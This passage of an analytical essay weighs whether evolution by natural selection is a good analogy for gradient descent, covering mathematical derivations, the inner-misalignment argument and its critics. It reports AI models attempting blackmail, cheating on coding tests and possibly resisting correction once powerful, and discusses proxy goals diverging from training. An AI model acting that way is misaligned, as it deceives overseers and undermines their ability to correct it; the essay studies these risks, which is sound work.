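Kucharavy and colleagues argue that large networks don't need such accuracy, because many directions lead to an acceptable result. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they found that the steps from different minibatches of four examples were most often about 80 degrees apart. If SGD can succeed with steps that differ so much in direction, a random step may not have to match any one of them closely. They then trained a network of 9,854 parameters with 20 random candidates per step, and after 800 steps it exceeded 60 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. But by their own calculation its steps were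 very unlikely to have been close to the gradient, so the experiment is better evidence that the search works than that it is equivalent to SGD.

### nostalgebraist's objections

nostalgebraist pointed out that minibatches give SGD's noise a structure that Sourbut's model lacks. Suppose that half of all minibatches favour raising two parameters, a and b, by equal amounts, and half favour lowering both. Over all the data, the gradient is zero. With a suitable learning rate, SGD still changes the parameters by (0.1, 0.1) or (−0.1, −0.1) at every step, so a and b always move together.

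In Sourbut's model, the score corresponds to the loss over all the data, which is flat in both directions. A mutation of (0.1, −0.1) is as likely to arise as one of (0.1, 0.1), and both have an even chance of surviving, so the movements of a and b are uncorrelated.

Sourbut answered that the contests could take place in randomly chosen environments, which would serve as minibatches. How well this works depends on how long each environment lasts. Suppose selection follows the logistic rule with β = 1, and the score rises by 1 per unit of a and of b in one environment and falls by 1 in the other. The mutation (0.1, 0.1) then survives 55 percent of the time in the first environment and 45 percent in the second. If each contest has a fresh environment, its overall chance of surviving is 50 percent, the same as for (0.1, −0.1), so the changes in a and b are still uncorrelated. If each environment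 lasts for 100 contests, the total changes in a and b over those contests have a correlation of about 0.11. The correlation reaches 0.5 when each environment lasts for about 800 contests, while SGD has a correlation of 1 in a single step. A search that compares many candidates on one minibatch does better than single contests, because the best candidate will usually change a and b in the same direction.

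He also argued that more realistic mutations would produce correlations, as geneticists often find. These correlations would reflect how genes affect traits, whereas those in SGD reflect the training data, so the two patterns need not match.

nostalgebraist raised another objection, asking when, if ever, the learning rate would be constant. In SGD with a constant learning rate, a slope ten times as steep gives a step ten times as long. Sourbut allows any survival rule in which a higher advantage never lowers the chance of surviving, so the step need not be proportional to the slope.

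It is constant for the logistic rule in the limit of small mutations, as the formula (β/4)σ²∇S shows, but not for mutations of a fixed size. In the one-number example, slopes of 2, 20 and 200 give average changes of 0.005, 0.038 and 0.05, whereas SGD would give 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5. Once the uphill mutant is almost certain to win, a steeper slope can't raise its chances much further. If the rule keeps every improvement and nothing else, the average step has the same length on every slope, even in the limit of small mutations. The objection therefore holds against the general claim, but not against the version with a smooth survival rule and very small mutations.

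nostalgebraist also objected to calling S the fitness, since S alone doesn't determine how many descendants to expect. With β = 1, a mutant with a score of 1 survives 73 percent of the time against a copy with a score of 0, but only 27 percent of the time against one with a score of 2. Sourbut replied that in Darwin's day the word meant how well an organism suited its surroundings, and compared S to a chess rating. That justifies the word, but a chess rating doesn't say how many games a player will win without some account of the opponents. In the same way, a result about climbing S is not yet a result about leaving more descendants.

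The most general objection was that we should expect the gradient to appear in the result. Mutations favour no direction, and at tiny distances only the slope of the score distinguishes one direction from another, so any average movement must lie along the gradient. By this standard, nostalgebraist argued, almost every optimizer that doesn't compute curvature would be equivalent to gradient descent, even *E. coli* drifting toward food.

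Such a standard ignores differences that can matter a lot. Adam often trains networks much faster than plain SGD, and the two tend to find different kinds of solutions. SGD also works well with fairly large steps, whereas the proofs about selection need tiny ones. With larger steps, selection responds to curvature. The slope is zero at both the top of a hill and the bottom of a valley, so a gradient step is zero at both. But a rule that keeps only improvements rejects every mutant at the top and keeps every mutant at the bottom.

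### Sourbut's defence and what the proofs establish

Sourbut considered most of these differences minor. He noted that engineers alter the step size and even the direction in many ways, and he doubted that the choice between SGD, momentum and Adam affects the conclusions people want from the comparison. He conceded that he hadn't shown the noise to be equivalent. nostalgebraist replied that whether a detail is minor depends on the conclusion, and that a true equivalence would hold regardless. At one point nostalgebraist doubted that any connection was stronger than "they both do local optimization and involve randomness". Sourbut objected that this leaves out the systematic movement along the slope.

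In a later review of his own post, Sourbut still endorsed the derivation but described its result more cautiously. He placed his models in the broad class of stochastic gradient methods and accepted that calling them "SGD" without qualification might mislead. He also listed things the models leave out, including new species, changing fitness, sexual selection, culture and learning within a lifetime. For specific predictions about networks, he expected direct evidence to outweigh the analogy with natural selection, but he thought the analogy was a reasonable starting point when there was no such evidence.

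Sourbut and Whitelam and colleagues show that an evolutionary step points, on average, in the same direction as a gradient step, given a fixed score, symmetric mutations and the limit of small mutations. Kucharavy and colleagues prove that evolutionary search can match an individual SGD step, but only if the search has unlimited candidates. None of these results shows that a real population has the step sizes or the noise of SGD.

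Agreement on average also doesn't guarantee similar outcomes. Suppose a score has equal peaks at −1 and 1 and a valley at 0, where every run starts. Noiseless gradient descent on the loss stays at 0 because the slope there is zero. With strong selection and small mutations, half of the mutating runs climb to each peak, so their average also stays at 0 even though none of them ends there.

Networks have many such equivalent peaks. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Whitelam and colleagues infer that mutation and gradient descent produce the same networks, so networks trained either way will handle new inputs equally well. Their conclusion follows when individual runs stay close to the average, as they did in their tests with small mutations and infinite β, but not when the runs scatter.

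People often conclude from evolution that selecting for systems that achieve something needn't produce systems that want it. Sourbut suggested in his review that the mathematics might lend this conclusion some support, though he had never thought it needed such support. The derivations have little bearing on the conclusion because, like Frank's law, they apply whether or not the thing that changes could have goals.

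## The case that a coarse likeness is enough to predict wrong inner goals

The best-known argument from human evolution to the goals of AI systems relies mainly on the coarse description of evolution and gradient descent as repeated small changes that tend to raise a score. It doesn't need Frank's law or Sourbut's derivation.

Hubinger and colleagues gave the careful version of this argument in 2019. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the popular version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They expand on its chapter about goals, "You Don't Get What You Train For", in the online *Resources for Chapter 4*.

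*IABIED Book Review*, a LessWrong post, retells the chapter's story of two aliens who try to predict what humans will want. One alien reasons that natural selection favours only reproduction, so humans will choose food purely for nourishment and have sex only to conceive. The other expects humans to have a variety of drives that usually lead to reproduction, and to keep following those drives even after learning about fitness. The second alien turns out to be right, since people enjoy sucralose, a sweetener without calories, and have sex with contraception.

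### Five premises

Together the two versions contain five premises:

1. The outer optimizer changes a system according to how well it scores, whatever goal the system has.
2. In varied surroundings, this tends to produce a system that searches for good actions itself, and so has an inner objective.
3. During shaping, many inner objectives score about equally well, and a proxy may even do better than the scored quantity would.
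4. When the system becomes more capable or its circumstances change, it finds ways to satisfy the proxy that don't raise the original score.
5. Humans are an observed case.

Hubinger and colleagues express premise 1 as a pair of equations:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_outer(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_inner(π | θ)]

A system with parameters θ produces the behaviour π_θ that is best for its inner objective, O_inner, and the outer optimizer selects the parameters whose behaviour gets the best score, O_outer. The inner objective affects the score only through behaviour, so two objectives that lead to the same behaviour during shaping get the same score. This premise uses only the coarse description.

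The argument needs premise 2 because most things a search produces, such as bottle caps, have no goals. Hubinger and colleagues support it with a toy model that measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of behaviours still being considered. Suppose the outer optimizer can supply 1,000 bits, giving the system one bit of search ability takes 50 of them, and the system can have at most 10 bits of search ability. The outer optimizer puts the remaining bits into ready-made habits, which it must spread over all the situations the system may face.

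With 10 situations, a system that doesn't search gets 100 bits of habit for each one, while a system with full search ability gets 60 bits (50 of habit and 10 of search). With 100 situations, the system without search gets 10 bits for each, while the searching system gets 15 (5 of habit and 10 of search). Search is therefore more useful when there are many situations and each needs a different behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this is why plants follow simple fixed rules, while animals with nervous systems can work out what to do on the spot.

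Premise 2 requires more than the coarse description. As the example of *E. coli* showed, it also depends on the search space, which must contain systems that search and a path of small improvements that leads to one.

Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red doors was one example of premise 3. In another, the score depends only on whether a lamp is lit, and pressing a button is the only way to light it. An agent that wants light therefore scores the same as one that wants button presses. The coarse description is enough to show that such ties can happen, but which tied objective a system ends up with depends on the update procedure and the search space.

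Premise 4 is about the finished system and its surroundings, so it uses none of the four descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well in training, but given the chance it will scatter the dust it has collected and sweep again. Soares gave a human example on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat healthily until people were able to invent Oreos.

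Behaviour can also diverge from the selection target late. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky puts the start of farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff. He writes that even then humans didn't immediately stop serving fitness, and that they stopped later, when they quickly acquired contraception and much other technology. If he is right, a long record of good behaviour gives little assurance about what a system will do once it has new options.

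Premise 5 is an observation about natural selection, and it is evidence about networks only if the coarse likeness is the relevant one. None of the five premises uses the law of change, though the matrix in that law may affect which of several tied objectives a system reaches.

### Why the details of the optimizer seem not to matter

Critics usually respond by listing differences between evolution and gradient descent. Pope objects that natural selection shapes a learner while gradient descent shapes behaviour, and *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to a breeder's work instead. *The Standard Analogy*, a LessWrong dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia, contains the usual answer. Doomimir accepts the differences but doesn't think they affect the lesson he draws. He appeals to human evolution because it is the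 only known case of an outer optimizer producing a general intelligence.

Hubinger and colleagues similarly group gradient descent with genetic algorithms as "local optimization processes". Both improve a system through small changes, based mainly on its performance. A comment on *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical LessWrong post, makes a general argument that doesn't depend on evolution, though evolution is one piece of evidence for it. The commenter argues that we can't tell from a low loss how a system achieves it, so we can't infer how the system will behave in new conditions without studying it further.

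This claim also applies to gradient descent, even though it uses slopes as well as scores. In the earlier toy network, each slope was an average of terms that included the error, so all the slopes are zero when all the errors are zero. SGD therefore doesn't change either of two networks that are exactly right on every training example, even if one would pursue light and the other button presses.

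The slopes do matter earlier, because they determine which of the two networks training reaches. So the argument is right that the details can't guarantee the intended goal, but they can still affect how often training finds it.

### How strong a conclusion the premises support

The weakest conclusion is that a process that selects for one thing can produce a system that pursues another. One real case is enough to establish it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this conclusion but says it is about the strongest that evolution can support. Even without the human case, the maze with red doors shows how such a mismatch could arise.

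A stronger conclusion is that a mismatch is likely. Hubinger and colleagues argue that when training can't distinguish between many objectives, most of the systems that do well will pursue proxies, because there are many more proxies than scored quantities. Suppose ten objectives fit the training equally well and only one is the scored quantity. If training picks among them at random, the chance of a mismatch is 90 percent. But if training strongly favours simple objectives and the scored quantity is the simplest of the ten, a mismatch will be rare.

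*IABIED Book Review* describes an objection to counting arguments. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points, and almost all of them predict the next point badly. If we only counted curves, we would expect large networks to fail on new data, but they often succeed because training favours some solutions over others. The same might be true of goals. The number of possible wrong goals therefore doesn't show that a wrong goal is likely without a further premise about which solutions training favours, and the coarse description doesn't contain one.

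Hubinger and colleagues give two other reasons to expect proxies. First, a proxy saves work. A child that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain is much simpler. Second, a proxy can come earlier in training. A system that pursues a proxy has to know how its actions affect the proxy, while a system that pursues the scored quantity may also have to know how the proxy affects the score. That extra knowledge is useless until the system knows how to affect the proxy, so a process of small improvements will tend to produce competent proxy-seekers first. Hubinger and colleagues add that such systems might later become better aligned.

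Their remaining reason applies better to humans than to networks. Early humans couldn't perceive DNA or see how their actions affected its spread, so a drive to spread it would have required a concept of DNA encoded in the genome. Food and pain are directly related to sensory input, so drives concerning them need much shorter genetic instructions. A network's concepts don't have to be encoded in a genome, and a language model's training data contains a lot of writing about what people value, so the model may easily acquire the concept of what its makers want.

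In his earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why natural selection didn't create agents who care purely about fitness and eat only because they have reasoned that food is necessary for reproduction. Part of his answer is that an agent capable of so much reasoning is hard to build. Human ancestors needed to eat long before any of them could reason about genes. A network might understand its makers' intentions much earlier in its training, in which case this explanation for the human mismatch wouldn't apply to it.

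Many people now understand fitness, however, without adopting it as a goal. The human case therefore shows that learning about the score needn't replace existing drives, but it doesn't show what happens when a system can represent the score before its drives have settled.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares draw the strongest conclusion, that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". *IABIED Book Review* explains how they can be so confident about the outcome while claiming to know so little about the goals. Someone who can't predict the winning lottery number can still be sure that a given ticket will lose. The comparison assumes that good goals are as rare among likely outcomes as winning tickets are, so the problem with counting applies here too.

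Their example is an imaginary chatbot, Mink, which a company trains to delight its users and keep them paying. Delighted users might satisfy Mink's inner objective only partly, as berries only partly satisfy a human taste for sweetness. With more power, Mink may discover its equivalent of sucralose, such as gibberish conversations with puppets that have replaced people. Training never penalized a preference for gibberish because no user ever typed it, just as our ancestors never encountered an artificial sweetener.

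In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia thinks aliens who studied early humans could have predicted that civilized humans would care about sex, sugar and fun, not about the frequency of their genes. Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could have done this, but says they would also foresee that chatbots will care about things for which English has no words. Yudkowsky and Soares's story supports Simplicia to some extent, since one of its aliens predicts the general kinds of human drive, although neither alien could easily have predicted sucralose in particular.

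Whether a general prediction is enough depends on what powerful systems do with nearly correct goals. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) hopes everyone will accept that humans don't maximize fitness. He considers his next claim more controversial, that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. His reason is that the best outcomes for two similar goals often lie at extremes, where the goals differ most. This claim about how a finished system optimizes may be true, but it doesn't follow from how selection or gradient descent shaped that system.

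### Are humans misaligned with fitness?

People in the AI debate usually speak of "inclusive genetic fitness", often using it loosely to mean the spread of an individual's genes. In biology, inclusive fitness counts an individual's own offspring plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. The commenter TurnTrout told So8res that the concept was under-defined for the way So8res used it.

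The usual examples of human misalignment don't all show the same thing. People's use of sucralose shows that they want sweetness for itself, not only for the calories it once indicated. But sweetening coffee with sucralose hardly affects how many descendants anyone leaves, so it is evidence about people's motives and not evidence that they reproduce less.

Contraception is better evidence about both. It lets people have sex while deliberately preventing pregnancy, even though the desire for sex evolved because sex produces children. Still, a couple who delay a birth until they can support a child may have as many surviving descendants as they would have had otherwise. Falling birth rates are harder to explain this way, since they suggest that many people could raise more children and choose not to.

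In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that most people do want children by arguing that few want as many as possible. Sperm banks pay their donors, whereas men who wanted to maximize their offspring would compete to donate and might pay for the chance. Most tyrants could have fathered thousands of children but didn't try. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces a child's DNA with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to disease. They expect that parents would eventually accept it if it proved safe, because parents care about their children and not about the DNA.

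Soares poses a similar thought experiment in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, asking readers whether they would give up their enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art for a mechanism that served fitness better. *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* replies that this offer frightens people because it involves invasive brain surgery. It instead imagines a genie presenting someone with a perfect mate who will die if ever exposed to fine art. It claims that most single people would want to meet this mate, and so can't care very much about art. But a perfect mate is another proxy for fitness, so being willing to give up art for love doesn't mean that someone is pursuing fitness itself.

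A woman who commented on *Some humans are fitness maximizers* claimed more directly to be one. During her first pregnancy, she had begun to feel part of an organism that extended over generations. Another commenter replied that a real maximizer of inclusive fitness would have felt the same way before the pregnancy, about an eighth as strongly for her cousins and a sixteenth for their children. The change in her feelings looks more like the start of a parental drive than a calculation about genes.

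### Counting copies, and counting traits

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures human success by something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans. By that measure humans are enormously successful, since there are more than eight billion of us and fewer than a million other great apes. If inner misalignment had been as disastrous as the pessimists expect, the human population shouldn't have grown this much.

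*The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that a stronger desire for children might have produced fewer people. Humans whose drives left them time for other things built an industrial civilization, and the population grew with it. A commenter objected that nobody could measure whether this trade-off was necessary. We can measure present reproduction, which the commenter described as much better than chance but much worse than the optimum.

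Soares and Yudkowsky reply that humans owe their success to conditions that may not last. They write in the supplement that whenever a technology has offered people more of what they like at the expense of fitness, people have accepted it. They expect the gap to widen as options multiply. This may be right, but their examples run from contraception, which people already use, to DNA-free children, which are still hypothetical. So far, the human case shows a clear mismatch of motives but only a partial mismatch of results, and a complete separation remains a forecast.

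Natural selection is also still acting on humans. If a desire for children is partly inherited, people who have it will leave more descendants even in a world with contraception, and the desire may spread. The equivalent for an AI would be further training after release, which could help only if the AI had not already done irreversible harm or learned to resist training.

The example of DNA-free children has a problem of its own. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that natural selection doesn't favour organisms for making more DNA molecules. If it did, we would expect each cell to carry many spare copies of the genome, since extra copies would take few resources to make, but human red blood cells get rid of their nuclei. With some exceptions, such as viruses, selection favours the spread of inherited traits, whatever material carries them. Parents whose children inherited their traits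 through some other molecule would still be passing on their genes in the sense that matters for heredity.

This objection is sound, but it affects only that example. A couple who use contraception to remain childless pass on neither traits nor molecules. The objection also leaves open whether parents want to pass on their traits for its own sake or simply love the children they have.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

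A different reply, made in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, is that natural selection never selected for fitness. In the earlier population of wolves, selection favoured long legs, and the wolves evolved them. The long-legged wolves' relative fitness of 1.43 measures how strong that selection was. The post concludes that, to the extent that the analogy with evolution holds, an AI is more likely to do what it was selected for.

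Simplicia makes the same kind of argument in *The Standard Analogy*. People say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, not for fitness, even though the cows that give the most milk leave the most calves. By the same standard, natural selection shaped humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. Humans do want to do many of these things, so they ended up wanting what they were selected to do.

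This description of the target is too easy to satisfy, because whatever drive an animal has, we can add the corresponding activity to the list of things that selection favoured. On the other hand, natural selection has no written score that would settle the matter in favour of fitness. A training program does have one, the loss, and there the favoured activities correspond to the behaviours that lowered it in training. A network that acquired a drive toward each of those behaviours might still fail to keep the loss low in new conditions, so describing the target this way doesn't remove the mismatch.

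A defender of the comparison made roughly this argument in a reply to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*. The defender agreed that calling fitness "the objective" was sloppy shorthand, but didn't see how the correction undermined the comparison with inner misalignment. Soares also accepts that natural selection can't want anything. He doubts that this is reassuring, because a powerful AI could conclude that human wishes were too incoherent to count as clear goals, and might not care about them even if they were clear.

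Alan Grafen, a theoretical biologist, gives the most formal argument for linking organisms to the goal of maximizing fitness. Starting from the Price equation, he compares changes in gene frequencies with the choices of an imaginary agent trying to maximize inclusive fitness. He proves several links between the two. For example, if every organism already does as well as such an agent could, selection has nothing to favour. If some organisms come closer to this standard than others, selection favours their genes. Grafen thinks such results justify biologists in treating organisms as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness.

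An animal can behave as if it were maximizing fitness without having fitness as its inner objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish an inner objective from a "behavioral objective", the goal an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of what a system does. Grafen's links concern behaviour and the selection acting on it. They don't require an animal to represent fitness, and they don't imply that behaviour which suited one environment will suit another, so both sides can accept them. If an animal's many drives together lead it to behave as a fitness maximizer would in its usual surroundings, those drives are successful proxies, as premise 3 would lead us to expect.

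Evolutionary psychologists have made the same distinction. According to a comment on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, researchers before the late 1980s often modelled animals as maximizers of inclusive fitness, mostly as a useful simplification. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby then rejected this as an account of how animals decide, and proposed that animals use specific mechanisms for problems such as finding food or a mate. On this account, humans carry out adaptations rather than maximize fitness, so they are misaligned even if they are numerous.

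### Whether the argument makes testable predictions

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares support their theory with parables and make no predictions about AI systems that anyone could test now. In the chapter on goals, the three count about 800 words of dialogue between the aliens and more than 1,400 words about Mink, but find "effectively zero empirical research" on whether current methods produce alien motives. They wrote for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in AI development continuing.

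Yudkowsky and Soares do list evidence in the online material, including Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and Grok making antisemitic remarks. They say these cases fit a theory of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human, and that such behaviour is rare in chatbots.

Such behavior isn't what the developers wanted, whether it seems human or alien, so it supports the claim that training can go wrong. But it isn't always evidence of inner misalignment. If a coding model was rewarded whenever its program passed the tests, the reward itself may have encouraged cheating on them, and the fault would lie in the reward.

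Barnett and colleagues are more troubled by how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour, which the two call weak evidence of good goals because companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. They argue that the cookies might be poisoned, but that it is unreasonable to suspect so without a specific reason.

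Suppose a chatbot with the intended goal would be friendly in 99 percent of ordinary conversations, and a chatbot with a proxy goal in 98 percent. By Bayes' rule, a friendly conversation then changes the odds between them by a factor of only 99/98. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such evidence is weak, as premise 1 implies, but for the same reason friendly conversations can't support their theory either. The suspicion that a chatbot has a proxy goal needs other grounds, and Barnett and colleagues don't think an analogy with evolution is good enough.

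Behaviour in unfamiliar situations is more informative. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that millions of people used AIs every day in situations that were not in the training data, and that they rarely if ever caught an AI plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the decisive situation is one in which an AI is powerful enough to succeed. Nobody can safely test that situation, so this part of their theory is hard to refute before such an AI exists.

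The weaker conclusions don't have this problem. Researchers can train a network in an environment where two goals earn the same score, then separate the goals and see which one the network pursues. An answer to the LessWrong question *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists other possible uses of the analogy. One compares evolutionary arms races, which are common, with machine learning, where attackers can usually stay ahead of defences against hostile inputs. The answer puts inner optimizers among its more tenuous suggestions. Even if the analogy got hostile inputs right, that would be little evidence about goals, because the two predictions rest on different features of evolution.

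Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, thinks many critics mistake an illustration for the whole argument. He was replying to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had listed ways in which AI developers have more control than natural selection does. Gillen reads the book as using evolution and examples from AI only to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. In his reading, the conclusion that disaster will follow depends on additional premises, namely that some of the complications are hard to detect or correct, and that some appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, revised its own thinking or built other AIs. Another participant in the discussion replied that very few readers would understand the book this way.

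If Gillen is right, the human case is weaker evidence than either side often assumes, and the additional premises need evidence from AI development. Barnett and colleagues find that evidence encouraging. They write that between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI made its models much more controllable by releasing them and fixing the problems it observed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method works only while an AI is too weak to resist correction, and that any flaw in its goals must be removed before it can resist.

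## The case that evolution searches over learners and gradient descent over behaviour

Humans are evidence about trained networks only if evolution and training are alike in whatever determines a system's goals. Pope argues that they aren't, because their search spaces differ. Natural selection adjusts a genome, which builds a brain that still has to learn almost everything it will know, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network that produces the behaviour.

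### A learner inside a search

A newborn animal has a brain that can learn and innate rewards such as pleasure at sweet tastes and pain at injury. When the animal dies, its learning is lost, and natural selection takes one small step as genomes that built more successful learners become slightly more common. Natural selection can change only the rewards and learning rules that later animals start with, not what a particular animal has learned.

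Pope supposes that a human brain makes two updates a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. He considers the estimate conservative, but it rests on an assumed rate, and it isn't clear what would count as one update in a brain.

The genome also has little room for knowledge. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) notes that the genome is under one gigabyte, while the human neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, or connections between nerve cells. Even if the entire gigabyte described synapses, it would supply only one bit for every 12,500 of them. Byrnes concludes that people learn almost all their knowledge during their lives. A comment on *The heritability of human values* similarly estimates that a few thousand lines of code might describe our innate rewards, but describing everything an adult likes might take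 millions or billions of lines.

These comparisons are rough. Byrnes later added that the number of synapses isn't the amount of stored information, since 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) warns that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm, so its size in gigabytes may be a poor guide to what it can specify. But the gap is so large that Byrnes's conclusion would hold even after a big correction.

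By contrast, engineers training a language model design the learner themselves and try out settings on small models. They then use most of their computing power on one large run and keep the weights it produces.

| | Human evolution | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What sets up the learner | A genome of under 1 gigabyte | Code that engineers write |
| What improves the setup | Natural selection | Engineers, who test it on small models |
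| What learning changes | More than 100 trillion synapses | Billions of weights or more |
| What happens to the result | It dies with the brain, except for what others have picked up | Engineers keep it and copy it |

In this table, gradient descent corresponds to the learning in a brain, and natural selection corresponds to the engineers.

### The human jump and the role of culture

Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet people have gone from making stone tools to making nuclear weapons. Soares expects something similar of AI, a "sharp left turn" in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but the training that made it behave well does not carry over to them.

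Pope thinks the jump in human capabilities had a cause peculiar to evolution. For most of the history of life, each generation learned a great deal and then lost it all. Culture let humans pass some of it on. If only a ten-thousandth of what a generation learns survives, that is still more than 100,000 brain updates for each step of natural selection. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, assuming a brain update adds at least as much lasting information as a generation of selection. On this account, the jump didn't require a sudden improvement in brains.

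Pope sees no such waste in AI development. To repeat the human jump for the same reasons, a developer would have to build an inner learner with an objective unrelated to human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Researchers have tried nested training with much smaller ratios. Model-agnostic meta-learning used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop. Pope also doubts that all the tuning OpenAI did for GPT-4 used as much computation as the final training run.

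Pope does think AI could advance quickly by other routes, such as AIs doing AI research or gathering their own training data. He expects these to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to test in advance. A comment on his essay adds another route, in which language models learn to keep improving by themselves without their learning going wrong.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the history in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). Animals passed on more than genes long before humans existed. Young animals imitate their parents, hormones in the womb affect offspring, and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when a monkey makes a hand movement and when it watches another monkey make the same one. Kulveit takes these neurons to be machinery for imitation. If evolution has produced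 such channels so often, he finds it suspicious that a huge gain from them should have been left unused.

He suggests that culture was a new evolutionary search, which began once people copied ideas faster than they forgot them. He imagines a world in which repeating a certain string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. In that world, our ancestors might have been able to pass on 128 bits for a long time, and the jump would have come only when someone found the right string. If the real jump was like this, a developer can't rule out another one by pointing out that AIs already transmit plenty of information.

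Some comments on Kulveit's post support Pope. One observes that Neanderthals made functionally identical stone tools for about half a million years, while the technology of *Homo sapiens* advanced at an increasing rate, which suggests that our species could transmit more. Another argues that a generation must pass on more new knowledge than is lost when its members die, and that no animal without symbolic language comes close. But one commenter places the real turning point at farming, which is only about 12,000 years old, while our species is about 300,000 years old. Either Pope's threshold, if knowledge built up slowly at first, or Kulveit's lucky discovery could explain such a delay.

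Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete. Besides coming up with ideas and passing them on, people have to pick out the good ones and build on them. Mathematicians did this for centuries without proof-checking software because they could judge for themselves whether an idea made sense. Language models already take in ideas on a vast scale, so Pope has reason not to expect a jump from transmission alone. But Byrnes thinks models could go far beyond what humans know if they also became able to select ideas and keep building on them.

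Pope concludes from his history that if we understand what caused the human jump, and AI development lacks that cause, evolution should play no part in our forecasts, even as an illustration. He imagines a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because its managers use landmines as hubcaps. Carmakers that don't do this can learn almost nothing from the explosions.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that this rule would exclude almost every historical comparison. He argued that if civilization had developed smoothly over millions of years and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, we would have found that reassuring about AI, so what actually happened must make us at least a little less reassured. He added that if companies fitted landmines as hubcaps and still dominated the market, we would learn something about trusting companies with safety.

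Mowshowitz and Pope can both be largely right. Suppose the human jump had a 95 percent chance of happening if there is a general tendency toward sudden jumps, and a 90 percent chance without one, because of evolution's peculiarities. The jump then raises the odds of a general tendency by a factor of only 1.06, whereas its absence would have halved them. So the human case is evidence for a general tendency, as Mowshowitz says, but very weak evidence if Pope is right about the cause. Kulveit's doubts about that cause make the evidence stronger. If the 90 percent fell to 30, the factor would be about 3.

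### Goals that the genome could not specify

Pope's argument about goals doesn't depend on what caused the jump. Natural selection could have made people want genetic fitness only if some of our ancestors had inherited a stronger tendency than others to value it. None of them had the concept, so this tendency didn't vary. In Lande's equation, a trait with no inherited variation doesn't respond to selection, however strong. So humans would have ended up without a desire for fitness even if learning systems usually came to want what their training scored. A language model doesn't face this obstacle, because text about human wishes appears throughout its training.

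Pope also denies that modern humans are an example of a system that was safe in training and went wrong when its environment changed. Each brain starts afresh and learns from the world it grows up in, so ancestral and modern humans are two training runs of similar learners on different data, whereas inner misalignment concerns a single trained network in new conditions.

He is right about acquired tastes, but innate rewards did come from the old environment. Each person starts with a new brain, but natural selection shaped its pleasure in sweetness when sweet foods contained calories, and that reward now responds to sucralose. Mowshowitz also doubted that fresh training runs are comforting. If a learner's values depend so heavily on its data and conditions, developers who keep training more capable models on new data with new methods can't assume that the next model will share the values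 of the last.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asks in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) how the genome could shape values at all. He compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree, but before training the engineer can't know which part of the network will hold it, and so can't write a program that counts the trees the AI believes exist. The genome likewise can't include a circuit that detects thoughts about death or cheating on a partner, because those concepts don't form in predictable places in the brain. But it can attach rewards to the senses, since the nerves from the eye, for example, arrive at predictable places, where a circuit could react to cute faces.

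Turner points out that people blind from birth develop a very different brain layout, which counts against the idea that concepts might form in roughly the same place in everyone and so be accessible to the genome at a fixed location. If caring about others depended on a circuit at such a location, blind people would lose that influence on their values. Turner has revised his confidence several times. After a conversation with another researcher, he gave an 8 percent chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events of this kind, and he later lowered it to 3 percent.

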